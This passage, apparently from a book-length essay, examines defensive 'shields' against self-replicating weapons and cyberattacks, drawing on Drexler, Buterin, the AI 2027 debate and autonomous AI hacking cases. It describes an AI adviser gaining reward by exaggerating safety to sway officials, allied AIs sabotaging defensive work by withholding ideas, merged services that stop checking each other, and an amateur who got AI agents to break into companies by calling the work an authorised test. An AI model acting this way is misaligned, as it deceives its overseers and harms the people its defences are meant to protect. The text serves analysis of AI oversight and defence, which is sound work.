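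The design service needs the most intelligence. Drexler divided such a service into smaller parts. One talks with the people who want the design, and another turns their wishes into a technical specification. The core then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidates, and stores the results in a library. People choose among the finished designs, which differ in cost and risk.

The service might still manipulate that choice. Suppose a countermeasure would save 1,000 lives, and officials would approve it half the time if it were described honestly, for an expected benefit of 500 lives. If exaggerating its safety raised the approval rate to 90 per cent, the expected benefit would be 900, so training the service on results would reward exaggeration. Drexler proposed scoring advice only by what would happen if people accepted it. Both descriptions would then score 1,000, so the service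 would gain nothing by exaggerating. He admitted that rival developers might still sell whichever adviser customers found most appealing.

### Which parts have to be fast

Let *n* be the number of replicators when the sensors notice them, *K* the number that the stored countermeasure can destroy, and *d* the doubling time. The time available is

*t* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*K* / *n*)

If the sensors detect a million replicators and the stock can destroy a trillion, the shield has about 20 hours to respond. Identification and release take a little over six, which leaves almost 14 for authorization. People could therefore approve this release themselves, but only if the countermeasure already existed, because designing and testing one takes three months. A thousand times more stock would add only ten hours, so the countermeasure would still have to be developed in advance.

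The slow services can do their work years before an attack. Drexler again proposed simulated contests between attacks and defences, this time biased in the attackers' favour. The winning countermeasures would go into storage, each with a description of the replicator it destroys. During an attack, the shield would only have to match a particle against a catalogue, check a permit and open a valve. Engineers also have the best chance of mathematically proving the limits of components this simple.

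Drexler similarly separated tactics from strategy. He accepted that the need for speed would push people to give AI control of tactical decisions such as missile defence. But a strategy can take years to write and still provide for an immediate response, as American nuclear strategy does. The officials responsible for the reservoirs could likewise decide in advance to permit a limited release when there is a near-certain match with a tested countermeasure.

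The shield is weakest against a replicator that isn't in the catalogue. Drexler expected that leaders with excellent AI advice would rarely need to change strategy superhumanly fast. That may be true of accidents, but an attacker who knows the catalogue will choose something outside it. The authorization service could still permit steps that operators can undo, such as closing the gates between reservoirs. If closing them slowed the replicator's doubling from once an hour to once a day, the 20 hours would become 20 days. The design service might adapt an existing countermeasure in that time, though nobody could test it fully.

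### Would an agent do the job better?

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that agents outperform tools that only answer questions. An agent can act on its conclusions without waiting for a person, and it often reaches better conclusions because it can choose what to examine and compute next. In the shield, an identification service that could order another sample would probably do better than one that had to judge from a single report.

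Drexler could accept this, because his services include agents. "Agents are great," he said in his talk. "The question is what kind and for what scope." A self-driving car plans and acts, but only until it reaches the address its passenger gave it. The identification service could likewise be an agent for ten minutes, with permission to order five more samples, and those limits would make it only slightly less useful.

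Limits are a much greater handicap when a job has no natural end. Someone who wants to get rich would gain from an AI that never stopped looking for ways to make money. Drexler conceded that people might well build such agents and that they would pose "particularly difficult problems". Defence against a clever attacker also has no natural end, because the defender has to respond to each new move, as a chess program does. If attackers changed their replicator after every release, the design service would have to run repeatedly throughout the attack. Each run would end, but the shield as a whole would keep pursuing the attackers.

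*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a LessWrong post, defines an AI as "wanting" a result if it keeps bringing the result about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. One reader objected that a person can plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that this shows only that a planner needn't want that particular outcome, not that it could plan without wanting anything. For a shield, how long the wanting lasts matters more. A design service can do what its owners need by persistently seeking a good countermeasure for a month and then stopping.

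In the same discussion, a defender of the post restated the claim that language models don't want things. He agreed that they don't seem to have preferences that stay consistent over time, unless someone connects them to software that tries to give them such preferences. Companies have since sold much software that comes close to this. In 2025 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic began selling agents that operate a web browser, or that write a program, run it and correct its errors over many steps. Customers can leave these agents working while they do something else. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reflected that habit in the title of a newsletter issue, *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026). In that issue he nevertheless credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services and not as one inscrutable agent.

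Both sides can find support in these products. Branwen was right that customers would want agents, but they bought many agents for assigned tasks. An agent that spends six hours repairing a program and then stops is still a bounded service. It would no longer be one if its owner gave it standing instructions, a lasting memory and permission to start new work. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, Drexler's model suggests that advanced AI need not be an agent or seek power by default, though there may be pressures in that direction.

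Drexler has kept to his view that general intelligence is a property of flexible systems of services, and restated it in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, which revisited his report in the light of large language models. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argued that people's expectations about intelligence come from having known only intelligences produced by biological evolution. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay by an admirer, says he has underexplored the question of when people might still want agents. That question matters for shields because defence against attackers who adapt is one of the likelier uses for agents.

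### Could the six services act as one agent?

In comments on Drexler's report, Richard Ngo raised the possibility that a system of services can act like an agent as a whole. Drexler called the case for treating any such system as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". His main reason was that an outsider can deal with the members separately. Officials could ask the testing service about a design without informing the design service, which they couldn't do with two parts of one mind. Members can also compete or criticise each other, and a service that works as a fixed function can't negotiate with other services or adjust its behaviour to suit them.

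He did concede that services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors" when people connect them. The shield could do this even if none of its services had ambitions of its own. Suppose the countermeasure breaks replicators into fragments that the sensors mistake for new replicators. The sensors report an outbreak, the authorization service grants a permit, and the next release makes more fragments. The shield would keep dosing the water and would restore the dose if anyone tried to dilute it. Permits that expire wouldn't help, because each false report would produce a new one. A monthly limit on the total dose, which only people could raise, would end the cycle.

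Ngo's objection is stronger if the builders train all six services together to leave as few replicators as possible. The testing and authorization services would then earn better scores by approving more releases, and they would no longer check anything. The builders could avoid this by training the testing service separately on a mix of sound designs and designs with planted faults, and scoring it on telling them apart.

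### The pressure to merge the steps

Operators would have a good reason to combine the services again. If handing work from one to the next takes four hours, merging them would leave one-sixteenth as many replicators to destroy when the release begins. The merged system would also be cheaper to run and would probably perform better in a drill.

Removing the separate authorization check would cause more wrongful releases even when no attack is under way. Suppose identification wrongly flags one harmless particle in 1,000, and authorization independently catches 99 of every 100 such mistakes. If the sensors report 10,000 harmless particles a year, a shield with both checks would make about one wrongful release every ten years, while a merged system that dropped the second check would make about ten a year.

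Drexler argued that senior leaders would keep their authority, because ceding it would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. That is plausible for the mandate, which they can revise without time pressure, but less so for decisions a water company's night shift makes during an outbreak. Testing is the step most likely to be skipped, because it takes longest and a crisis provides the best excuse. The owners could prepare by agreeing in advance on an emergency permit for a small dose of a partly tested countermeasure in one reservoir. Operators would then have a quick option that didn't bypass the checks altogether.

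### Using the same services to attack

Dividing the shield into services doesn't stop other people from using them, or similar ones, to attack. The testing service could be especially harmful, because an attacker who could submit replicators to it would learn which ones survive every stored countermeasure, and could keep improving them until one did. The contests that fill the catalogue would also produce a library of tested weapons, and the release service would give attackers a way to deliver them to every reservoir. Better alignment wouldn't help, because each service would be doing what its user asked.

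Drexler called AI services neutral in their uses and said in his talk that their power to amplify the purposes of bad actors scared him. He also expected them to make AGI easier to build, and thought somebody would probably build it unless others actively prevented it. His answer was to prepare strong defensive services in advance. He argued that an AI with superhuman abilities dominates the world only if nobody else has similar ones, so a world that already had such services could live with hostile agents. Defenders could give themselves large advantages in intelligence-gathering and equipment.

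This case repeats the home-ground argument and depends on the same head start. Drexler's services must be numerous, well tested and in place before anyone builds a hostile agent of comparable ability. He described his proposal as an abstract sketch and left open how rival governments would agree on it.

### When services escape the regress

Dividing the work among services solves the guardian regress only where it makes something easier to check, as it often does in the water example. A modest laboratory can test whether a countermeasure destroys a replicator, even if only a superhuman system could have designed it. An ordinary program can verify that a permit is valid. The services that act directly on the world can therefore be weaker than the one that designs the countermeasure, and people can understand them. The authorization service must also refuse by default and be unable to change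 its own mandate, so that a failure leaves the valves shut. Someone with no stake in the release must be able to halt the whole chain.

Missed threats are still the hardest errors to detect, so the owners would need a second identification service, built differently, to re-examine a share of the samples the first had cleared. Harmful effects of a countermeasure can be similarly hard to detect, because a two-month test will not reveal one that takes ten years to appear.

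Dividing the work among separate services only hides the regress if one capable system is behind them all. That system could be a coordinator that decides which services to run, what to ask them and which of their answers to pass on. It could also be a single AI model that performs all six services, so that an input that deceives the designer also deceives the tester.

The hardest version to notice concerns upgrades. Drexler observed that the services which develop other services are products of such services, a regress he called "loopy, not infinite". A loop avoids an endless series of guards, but without an independent check somewhere, a fault can go round it indefinitely. If a single development service writes the updates for all six parts of the shield, the owners' separation of those parts lasts only until the next update. Whoever controlled that service could change the sensors, the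 tests and the permits together, leaving the owners with a guardian AI they never decided to build.

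## The case for hardening targets instead of attacking threats

Some writers would avoid the guardian regress by relying as far as they can on defences such as air filters, which can't attack anyone and so don't need a second machine to guard against them. The best known is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, who named his programme "d/acc" in a 2023 essay. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes the aim as building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving central authorities more power.

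He thinks these two aims depend on each other. Where attacking is easy, people face either a constant risk of catastrophe or a protector who stays in charge permanently. They can do without the protector where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. He also argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger, citing Covid, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge as airborne.

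### Armouring the sheep

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous power while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, even though it has cures for cancer and ageing arriving by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

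He concluded that defence should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting down threats requires somebody to watch everyone, and rival powers would see each other's systems for doing so as dangerous. A powerful AI could also take over a central defence and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. An AI that took over a building's air filters could switch them off, but it would not gain a weapon.

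Buterin illustrates a hardened world with a pandemic in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, and by the next day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people rely on filtered air, and about 60 per cent also put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak ends in two months.

This defence is partly active, since the testers look for the virus. A hardened society would still sense and identify threats, the first two steps of an active shield, but people would decide for themselves how to respond, and no machine would have the authority to strike.

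### The argument against one dominant AI

Buterin disagrees most strongly with the idea that the only safe path is to build one AI that wins the race and make sure it is aligned. If the winner turns out to be misaligned, nobody will have the means to resist it, because the plan was to leave everyone else behind. He also expects political pressure to tie such an AI closely to the military, which would make it harder to align.

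Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with this criticism and also agreed that opposing open-source AI becomes riskier if safety depends on others keeping up with the leader. Another commenter pointed out that enthusiasts have already removed the safety training from many open models, so spreading AI widely helps attackers too.

Buterin had some evidence that the public dislikes AI monopolies. In nine polls he ran on social media in 2023, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting any single group control it. The physicist Michael Nielsen objected in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's followers tend to be people who already want alternatives to state-run currency. Buterin was not confident in a balance among many AIs either, because keeping Ethereum decentralized had taken constant effort and he feared that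 the strongest AI would quickly pull ahead of the rest.

### How far hardening can go

Hardening can end an outbreak by itself, without anyone having to find every case, if it brings the reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) below one. At 0.8, for example, a release that infects 1,000 people leads to about 5,000 cases in total before the outbreak dies out.

For airborne disease, Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, which he gives as "perhaps 10-20x". He says this would stop even measles. Textbooks usually put the reproduction number of measles at 12 to 18 in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would just about stop it, but a tenfold cut would leave each case infecting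 1.2 to 1.8 others on average.

Coverage matters even more than the quality of the filters. If each measure reached only half of the people and places it was meant for, together they would cut transmission roughly threefold. The reproduction number of the first strain of Covid would fall from about three to close to one, the threshold for sustained spread. Hardening also doesn't undo the release. An attacker who could infect a million people directly would still cause about five million cases at a reproduction number of 0.8.

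Buterin has the highest hopes for software. He expects that once anyone can use an AI that finds bugs or proves code correct, developers will run it before they release a program, leaving attackers few flaws to find. He admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts, and his trend line for falling bug rates comes from a survey that he had an AI tool compile. He also accepts that an attacker who gets such a tool first will find many bugs before developers have it too.

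Even software without bugs would give access to a thief who has a valid password. Someone has to notice the thief and lock the account, which is an active response, though a mild one that the owner can reverse. Buterin expects some bugs to remain because human intentions are complicated, but not in the critical systems that keep people alive.

Hardening works less well against physical attack. Kokotajlo pointed out that societies deal with murder by pursuing murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Buterin had written in 2023 that he didn't want a world of literal body armour. He put more weight on resilient supplies, since he thought most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation. Local production of food, power and medicine would prevent many of those deaths without threatening anyone.

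But stockpiles don't stop drones. Buterin leaves mosquito-sized killer drones out of his argument about biological threats, and his plan requires local authorities, human or AI, to run defences against drones. Those defences would have to shoot drones down or disable them, so they are small active shields. Buterin accepts these shields but rejects a single owner for all of them.

Hardening is weakest against things that copy themselves outdoors. Buterin also leaves out mirror life, saying only that it is clearer how to defend against it and that it couldn't bring a sudden, complete victory. Mirror organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Filters in buildings would not protect soil, crops or forests from mirror life or from Drexler's replicators. People could slow the spread, as the operators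 did by closing the gates between reservoirs in the earlier example, but they would still need a way to destroy the replicators or to stop anyone from making them.

### When attack has too great an advantage

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that defensive acceleration can prevent a catastrophe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they argue that it would have to work in every relevant domain, and they expect some weapons, including biological ones, to be much easier to make than to defend against.

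Though Buterin calls a full biological war with an AI extremely dangerous whatever people do, he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position, since it would have a lot to lose. This is reasonable for that kind of attacker, but it doesn't work for the suicidal terrorists whom Barnett and Scher have in mind. Nobody can threaten them with anything they fear, so the defence has to stop their attacks.

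Nielsen raised the most extreme case, technologies he calls "recipes for ruin", which are like Bostrom's black balls. He thinks d/acc is very sensible if there are none. If there are some, he sees no sensible strategy except not discovering them, and d/acc doesn't explain how to avoid discovering them.

This objection also applies to active shields, and it is a reason to stop people from making such weapons at all, as Joy and the advocates of a guardian proposed. Barnett and Scher suggest that strong controls on supply chains could make defensive acceleration more viable, and mention monitoring DNA synthesis as a low-cost measure. But such controls would require some central authority, which Buterin wanted to minimise.

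### Would anyone build the defences in time?

Buterin thought the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay was that, if general AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there may not be time to re-equip the world's buildings and rewrite its software. Kokotajlo thought a careful rival with an aligned AI could foil any particular attack but would probably be too far behind. He considered a six-month lead too large to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

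Tom Davidson, who researches AI and its economic effects, replied that building things in the physical world takes years, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. That is a good point about factories and armies, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where an attacker doesn't have to build anything physical.

Defenders could also start early, since ventilation and secure software don't require superintelligence. But they may not. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI. One reason for such delays, according to Nielsen, is that companies supply too little safety because it is a public good, which benefits people who don't pay for it. He wrote that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created.

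Part of Buterin's remedy is to make the users of AI, and some of the companies that supply it, liable for the damage it does. He would also consider liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophic attack, which would give a laboratory or power company a financial reason to secure its machines. But a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its own value, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

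If that weren't enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would apply to every chip or none, so it would be hard to exempt an army. He calls this a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The pause would also deprive defenders of most of the computing power they could use to design defences, so they would have to rely more on human engineers.

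Kokotajlo preferred international coordination on AI development, which he thought was reasonably likely to work even if attack generally beats defence. He compared it to the United Nations Security Council, a single authority that no one country controls. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a binding treaty. Weinberger accepted that the United States and China could in principle make a treaty without the Council, but they are the two countries racing each other.

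Buterin and Kokotajlo agree on more than their argument suggests. Buterin also wants to slow superintelligence down, probably through a treaty on advanced hardware, and he worries that armed forces would exempt themselves. They disagree about how much hardening would help if the treaty failed. Buterin thinks it could make a difference. Kokotajlo accepts that it might prevent a sudden, complete defeat, but not that it would win the war. If Consensus-1 controlled the robot armies of the United States and China, an unhackable power grid would not be enough to protect France.

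### Who designs the armour

A hardened world would use a lot of AI, but mostly for design and construction. An AI could find flaws in a hospital's software, design a cheaper air filter or work out a vaccine. Once installed, the filter needs electricity and cleaning but no judgement, so the AI that designed it could be switched off.

The AI could still do the work badly on purpose. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that in the *AI 2027* scenario the best AIs are all allied with one another, and all the defensive technology would come from them. They could fail to produce whatever would stop their takeover, or produce a poor version. Having more companies build AIs might not help, because they would train them with similar methods on similar data.

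Davidson thought people could catch an AI that sabotaged defensive work by withholding good ideas. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that by then the company's leaders would trust the AI, and the few employees who didn't couldn't convince the others. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company were suspicious. Davidson's test also can't detect missing ideas that the experts couldn't have had themselves.

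Anyone with a particle counter can test an air filter. Because a filter traps particles without identifying them, it would be hard to design one that lets a single chosen virus through. A vaccine is harder to check, because it might protect people from every known disease but leave them open to one that the AI planned to release.

This problem is worse in Buterin's more ambitious proposals. For the end of the *AI 2027* timeline, he imagines a wearable device that prints medicines and injects them in real time to protect its owner from arbitrary infections and poisons. Although he presents it as personal armour, it would be an active shield for one person, because it would detect threats and act on them faster than the wearer could judge. Whoever wrote its updates could use it to poison every wearer.

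## Does defence need machine speed? The evidence from computer security

Computer security is the one field in which automated defenders already face automated attackers every day. Its history shows how fast attacks move, how long people take to respond, and what would have stopped the attacks without a faster response.

### The worm that outran people

Early on 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began spreading among computers running a Microsoft database program. It was 376 bytes long, so a copy fitted into a single packet, the unit in which computers send data over the internet. An infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.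 Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all.

Slammer's growth from one machine to 75,000 took about 16 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, these would have taken under two and a half minutes, but Slammer took longer because its own traffic clogged the network. Code Red, an earlier worm, doubled every 37 minutes in 2001, so the same growth would have taken it about ten hours, and people could respond while it was still spreading.

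Defenders reacted quickly to Slammer too. Within an hour, many sites were blocking port 1434, the numbered channel the worm used. By then the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine, so blocking the port reduced traffic but prevented few infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

Two other facts about Slammer complicate that conclusion. Six months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch that fixed the flaw, and patched machines were safe however fast the worm spread. Blocking port 1434 was harmless only because little important traffic used it. In their journal article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues warned that if the worm had used the port for web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. An automatic defence could have blocked that port everywhere within seconds.

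Worms could in principle be far faster. A year later some of the same researchers simulated a "flash worm", whose author has listed the vulnerable machines and planned the route between them in advance. According to the summary quoted in *The math behind Flash Worms*, on Granneman's blog, the simulated worm reached 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. An automated defence that has to notice the worm, choose a response and send out instructions would probably also be too slow. Only protection already in place would help, such as a patch or a barrier between parts of a network. Machine speed is therefore most useful against threats that are too fast for people to stop but slow enough for an automated defence to detect and stop.

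### Break-ins without a human operator

Slammer used one method against every target. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described an attacker's system, which Google calls exploit_agent, that could work out new methods for itself. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Google found the software on a server left open to the internet. It used several language models to compare website programs before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update had fixed, and write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in. It then attacked sites that had not yet installed the update, without human approval.

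The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not say how many organisations the attacker had broken into. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not explicitly connect the data to any exploit the system had written. Google's announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, says that defending at human speed "isn't feasible" and then recommends a Google product, so Google has a commercial interest in the claim.

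Other cases from 2026 show the speeds involved more clearly. In August, two flaws in office printer software became public, and researchers with AI tools wrote working attacks in a day or less. By the fourth day an attacker, probably also using AI, was hitting hundreds of organisations. Inside one of them, the attacker went from a first foothold to the most powerful account on the network within minutes. The FBI reported that some intruders using ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit, went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in less than three hours.

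Some campaigns were less automatic than they sounded. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI system picked targets and launched attacks by itself, but the attacker carried out the confirmed break-ins by hand. AI attackers are also noisy, and Google says they sometimes pursue targets that don't exist. Most importantly for defenders, Google found that the break-ins relied on stolen passwords and missing updates, as they did before AI.

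### What automated defenders have achieved

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first large contest between automated defenders, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in August 2016. Seven computers competed for almost ten hours without human help. Each had its own copies of deliberately flawed programs that the organisers had written. It had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and break into its rivals' copies. The scoring multiplied a program's performance by its security, so a repair that stopped the program working earned nothing.

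Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize in DARPA's contest. It then came last in a contest against teams of human hackers. The programs in DARPA's contest ran on a simplified operating system, so Mayhem's win was weak evidence of how well such a machine would protect ordinary software.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The seven finalists combined language models with older tools that feed unusual inputs to a program until it crashes. Each system had to prove that a flaw was real by producing an input that triggered it, and write a repair that didn't break the program. DARPA reported that the finalists together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and repaired 11. The average task took about 45 minutes and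 cost about $152.

Those results are impressive for the price, but they combine the work of seven systems, and no single system did as well. The organisers could count the planted flaws that every system missed, but nobody knows how many real flaws remained. A weak checker has the same difficulty when a shield reports that it found no threats, because the checker cannot tell whether the shield missed any.

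Companies have since used similar systems outside contests. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers were preparing to exploit. TechRepublic's *Google's Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit* explains that human analysts had noticed signs of a coming attack and passed them on, so the AI was searching with a hint. Google DeepMind's CodeMender writes the repairs as well. Announcing it in October 2025, the company said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that people had reviewed all of them. Reviewers can easily manage that rate of about three a week, but they could not manage thousands.

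Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to offer a limited group of organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix old bugs before attackers had similar tools. This is a small-scale version of Drexler's leading force, and its value depends on how soon others catch up.

In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud (2026) expects defenders to win in the end. He argues that developers will build vulnerability-finding AI into their work and that code will become harder to exploit than ever. But he warns of a risky period first, while defenders are still hardening old software and attackers have the same skills. Old equipment may never be hardened. After a cyberattack on French supermarkets in October 2026, the manufacturer Danfoss said that most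 of the refrigeration systems that failed were older models that no longer received updates.

### NATO's plan for a defensive agent

Repairing flaws does not remove an intruder who is already inside. A NATO research group that began work in 2016 designed a software agent to remove such intruders. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) describes how the agent would patrol military networks, find hostile programs, and "destroy or degrade" them. The group wanted a reference architecture, a common plan that would let agents from different countries work together. No NATO country had such an agent at the time.

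The plan puts the agent on the machine it defends or on that machine's network. A vehicle in combat may have to keep radio silence or may have lost communications, and it is unlikely to have a security expert on board. Its systems may also need a response faster than a person could decide on one. Theron and colleagues would leave office systems, and command systems in peacetime, to security staff monitoring them from a central site.

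The agent has five main functions:

- **Sensing and identifying the state of the world.** It collects data about the machine and about itself, and compares them with patterns it has learned to see whether something is wrong.
- **Planning and selecting actions.** It chooses possible responses from a repertoire. A separate component then checks them against the agent's goals and the technical constraints, removes unsuitable steps, and adds precautions.
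- **Collaboration and negotiation.** It shares information and agrees on plans with other agents or a central command.
- **Execution.** It carries out the chosen plan.
- **Learning.** It uses experience to improve its later decisions.

Theron and colleagues also require the agent to avoid harming the system it protects. When it is unsure, it should call a human supervisor or the central command. It can move to another machine when attacked, switch to a fail-safe mode or, as a last resort, destroy itself.

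The agent can't call for help when the vehicle is out of contact, and such periods are one of the main reasons for having an agent on board. An attacker who learned how to trigger the fail-safe mode or the self-destruction could remove the defender without beating it. Learning in the field is also risky, because the agent is no longer quite the one that engineers tested, and some of its experience comes from the enemy.

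Theron and colleagues saw an advantage in groups of agents whose behaviour is hard to predict, because this might confuse hostile software. It would also make the agents harder for their owners to check. That may be acceptable for an isolated warship under attack, which would otherwise have no defence, but a hospital with a security team on call has less reason to accept it.

### Hutchins's case against AI defenders

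Two months before Google's report, *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) argued that security companies were using a false story about AI attackers to sell AI defenders. Marcus Hutchins is a British security researcher known for stopping WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom.

He first pointed out that automated attacks are old. In 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under a day, and neither it nor the later Slammer worm needed AI. Language models are slow by comparison, since WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

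Attackers who work by hand have also been getting faster for years. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or greater access. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Hutchins thought AI was probably not the cause, since the average was already falling before ChatGPT appeared.

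He found that most of the delay came after the alarm. In many organisations, the staff who see an alert can't disconnect a machine themselves. They report it, and other departments discuss what to do, which can take days. An AI that judged the alert instantly would make little difference if disconnecting the machine still took 30 minutes, because the average attacker would already have moved on to other machines.

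Hutchins preferred prevention. Many intruders steal passwords stored in a computer's memory and use them to reach other machines. A Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps those passwords where intruders can't read them, so the theft fails however fast the intruder is. Other measures give every machine a different administrator password and block unnecessary connections between machines. For intruders who get through anyway, Hutchins wanted software to isolate the machine and lock the account as soon as it detects password theft. Most security products can already do this without AI.

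Hutchins's claim that attackers had hardly adopted AI was less well supported. He cited, among other evidence, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending it. He estimated that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and said that criminals could hire people for less.

flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply on a security blog, objected that criminals couldn't buy Mythos Preview at any price, because Anthropic had given access to only about forty organisations. The relevant comparison was with cheap models that anyone could use. The blogger cited an amateur in Addis Ababa who had broken into at least fourteen companies with commercial AI agents by telling them that the work was an authorised test. But he agreed with almost all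 of Hutchins's remedies.

Events since then have mostly confirmed the blogger's view of both questions. In November the FBI said researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, so attackers are clearly adopting AI. But if AI-run attacks still depend on stolen passwords and missing updates, Hutchins's measures would stop many of them.

Hutchins's argument also supports machine speed more than his title suggests. The automatic quarantine he describes detects a threat and acts against it before anyone reviews the decision, so it is a small active defence. He objects to putting a language model in charge of it.

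### Which jobs need speed, and which need skill

Most of this disagreement comes from treating defence as one job. The table separates the jobs and gives the time defenders had, or could expect, in the cases above.

| Job | Time available | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Closing known weaknesses | Six months before Slammer | Routine work |
| Finding and repairing unknown flaws | Until an attacker finds them, which may take years | Skill |
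| Installing a newly published fix | One to four days for the printer flaws | Routine work, done sooner than before |
| Containing an intruder | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds in the fastest case | Speed |
| Investigating and restoring the system | Hours or days, if containment worked | Skill and judgement |

AI has changed the second and third jobs most. It can supply the skill needed to find flaws, and it has shortened the time attackers need to work out an attack from a published fix. India's cyber-security agency now asks organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours "where feasible" if attackers are already using them. A person can still approve a repair in that time, but not if approval has to wait for a monthly meeting.

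Only containment needs a response faster than a person can review, and it needs much less intelligence. An automatic quarantine can make a lot of mistakes and still be worthwhile. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, *L* is the loss from a successful attack and *c* is the cost of isolating an innocent machine, and isolation always stops the attack, then isolating at once is better than ignoring the alert when

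*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

Suppose a wrongly isolated computer costs a company $200 in lost work and a successful attack costs $2 million. Isolating a computer after every alert is worthwhile if more than one alert in 10,000 is real. With 1,000 false alarms and two real attacks a year, the company would lose $200,000 in work and avoid $4 million in losses from attacks.

These figures are invented, and the real error rate matters a great deal. Hutchins says that alerts about password theft have low false positive rates but gives no number. A mistake would also be much worse than average on some machines, such as the computer that controls the hospital's ventilators, so that computer needs its own rule.

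Attackers can also exploit an automatic response. If a program isolates every machine that shows signs of an intruder, someone who can fake those signs could shut down the whole company. Its owners could require a person's approval after the first 100 machines, but a worm as fast as Slammer would infect more than that in about a minute. A barrier that already separates the office computers from the rest avoids this choice, which is another reason to prefer prevention where possible.

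Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article from May 2026, argues that AI defenders should act alone only if they understand what a machine is for, have tightly limited powers, can reverse their actions quickly, and can explain them. It adds that a bored analyst who approves decisions without understanding them is no safeguard. Reversing an action can be harder than it looks. When a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in 2024, staff had to repair many of them by hand.

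### Teaching defenders to attack

Some researchers think that defenders also need to be good at breaking into systems. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that a shortage of skilled attackers once protected most organisations. A tailored attack took months of expert work, so criminals reserved these for valuable targets and used generic attacks on everybody else.

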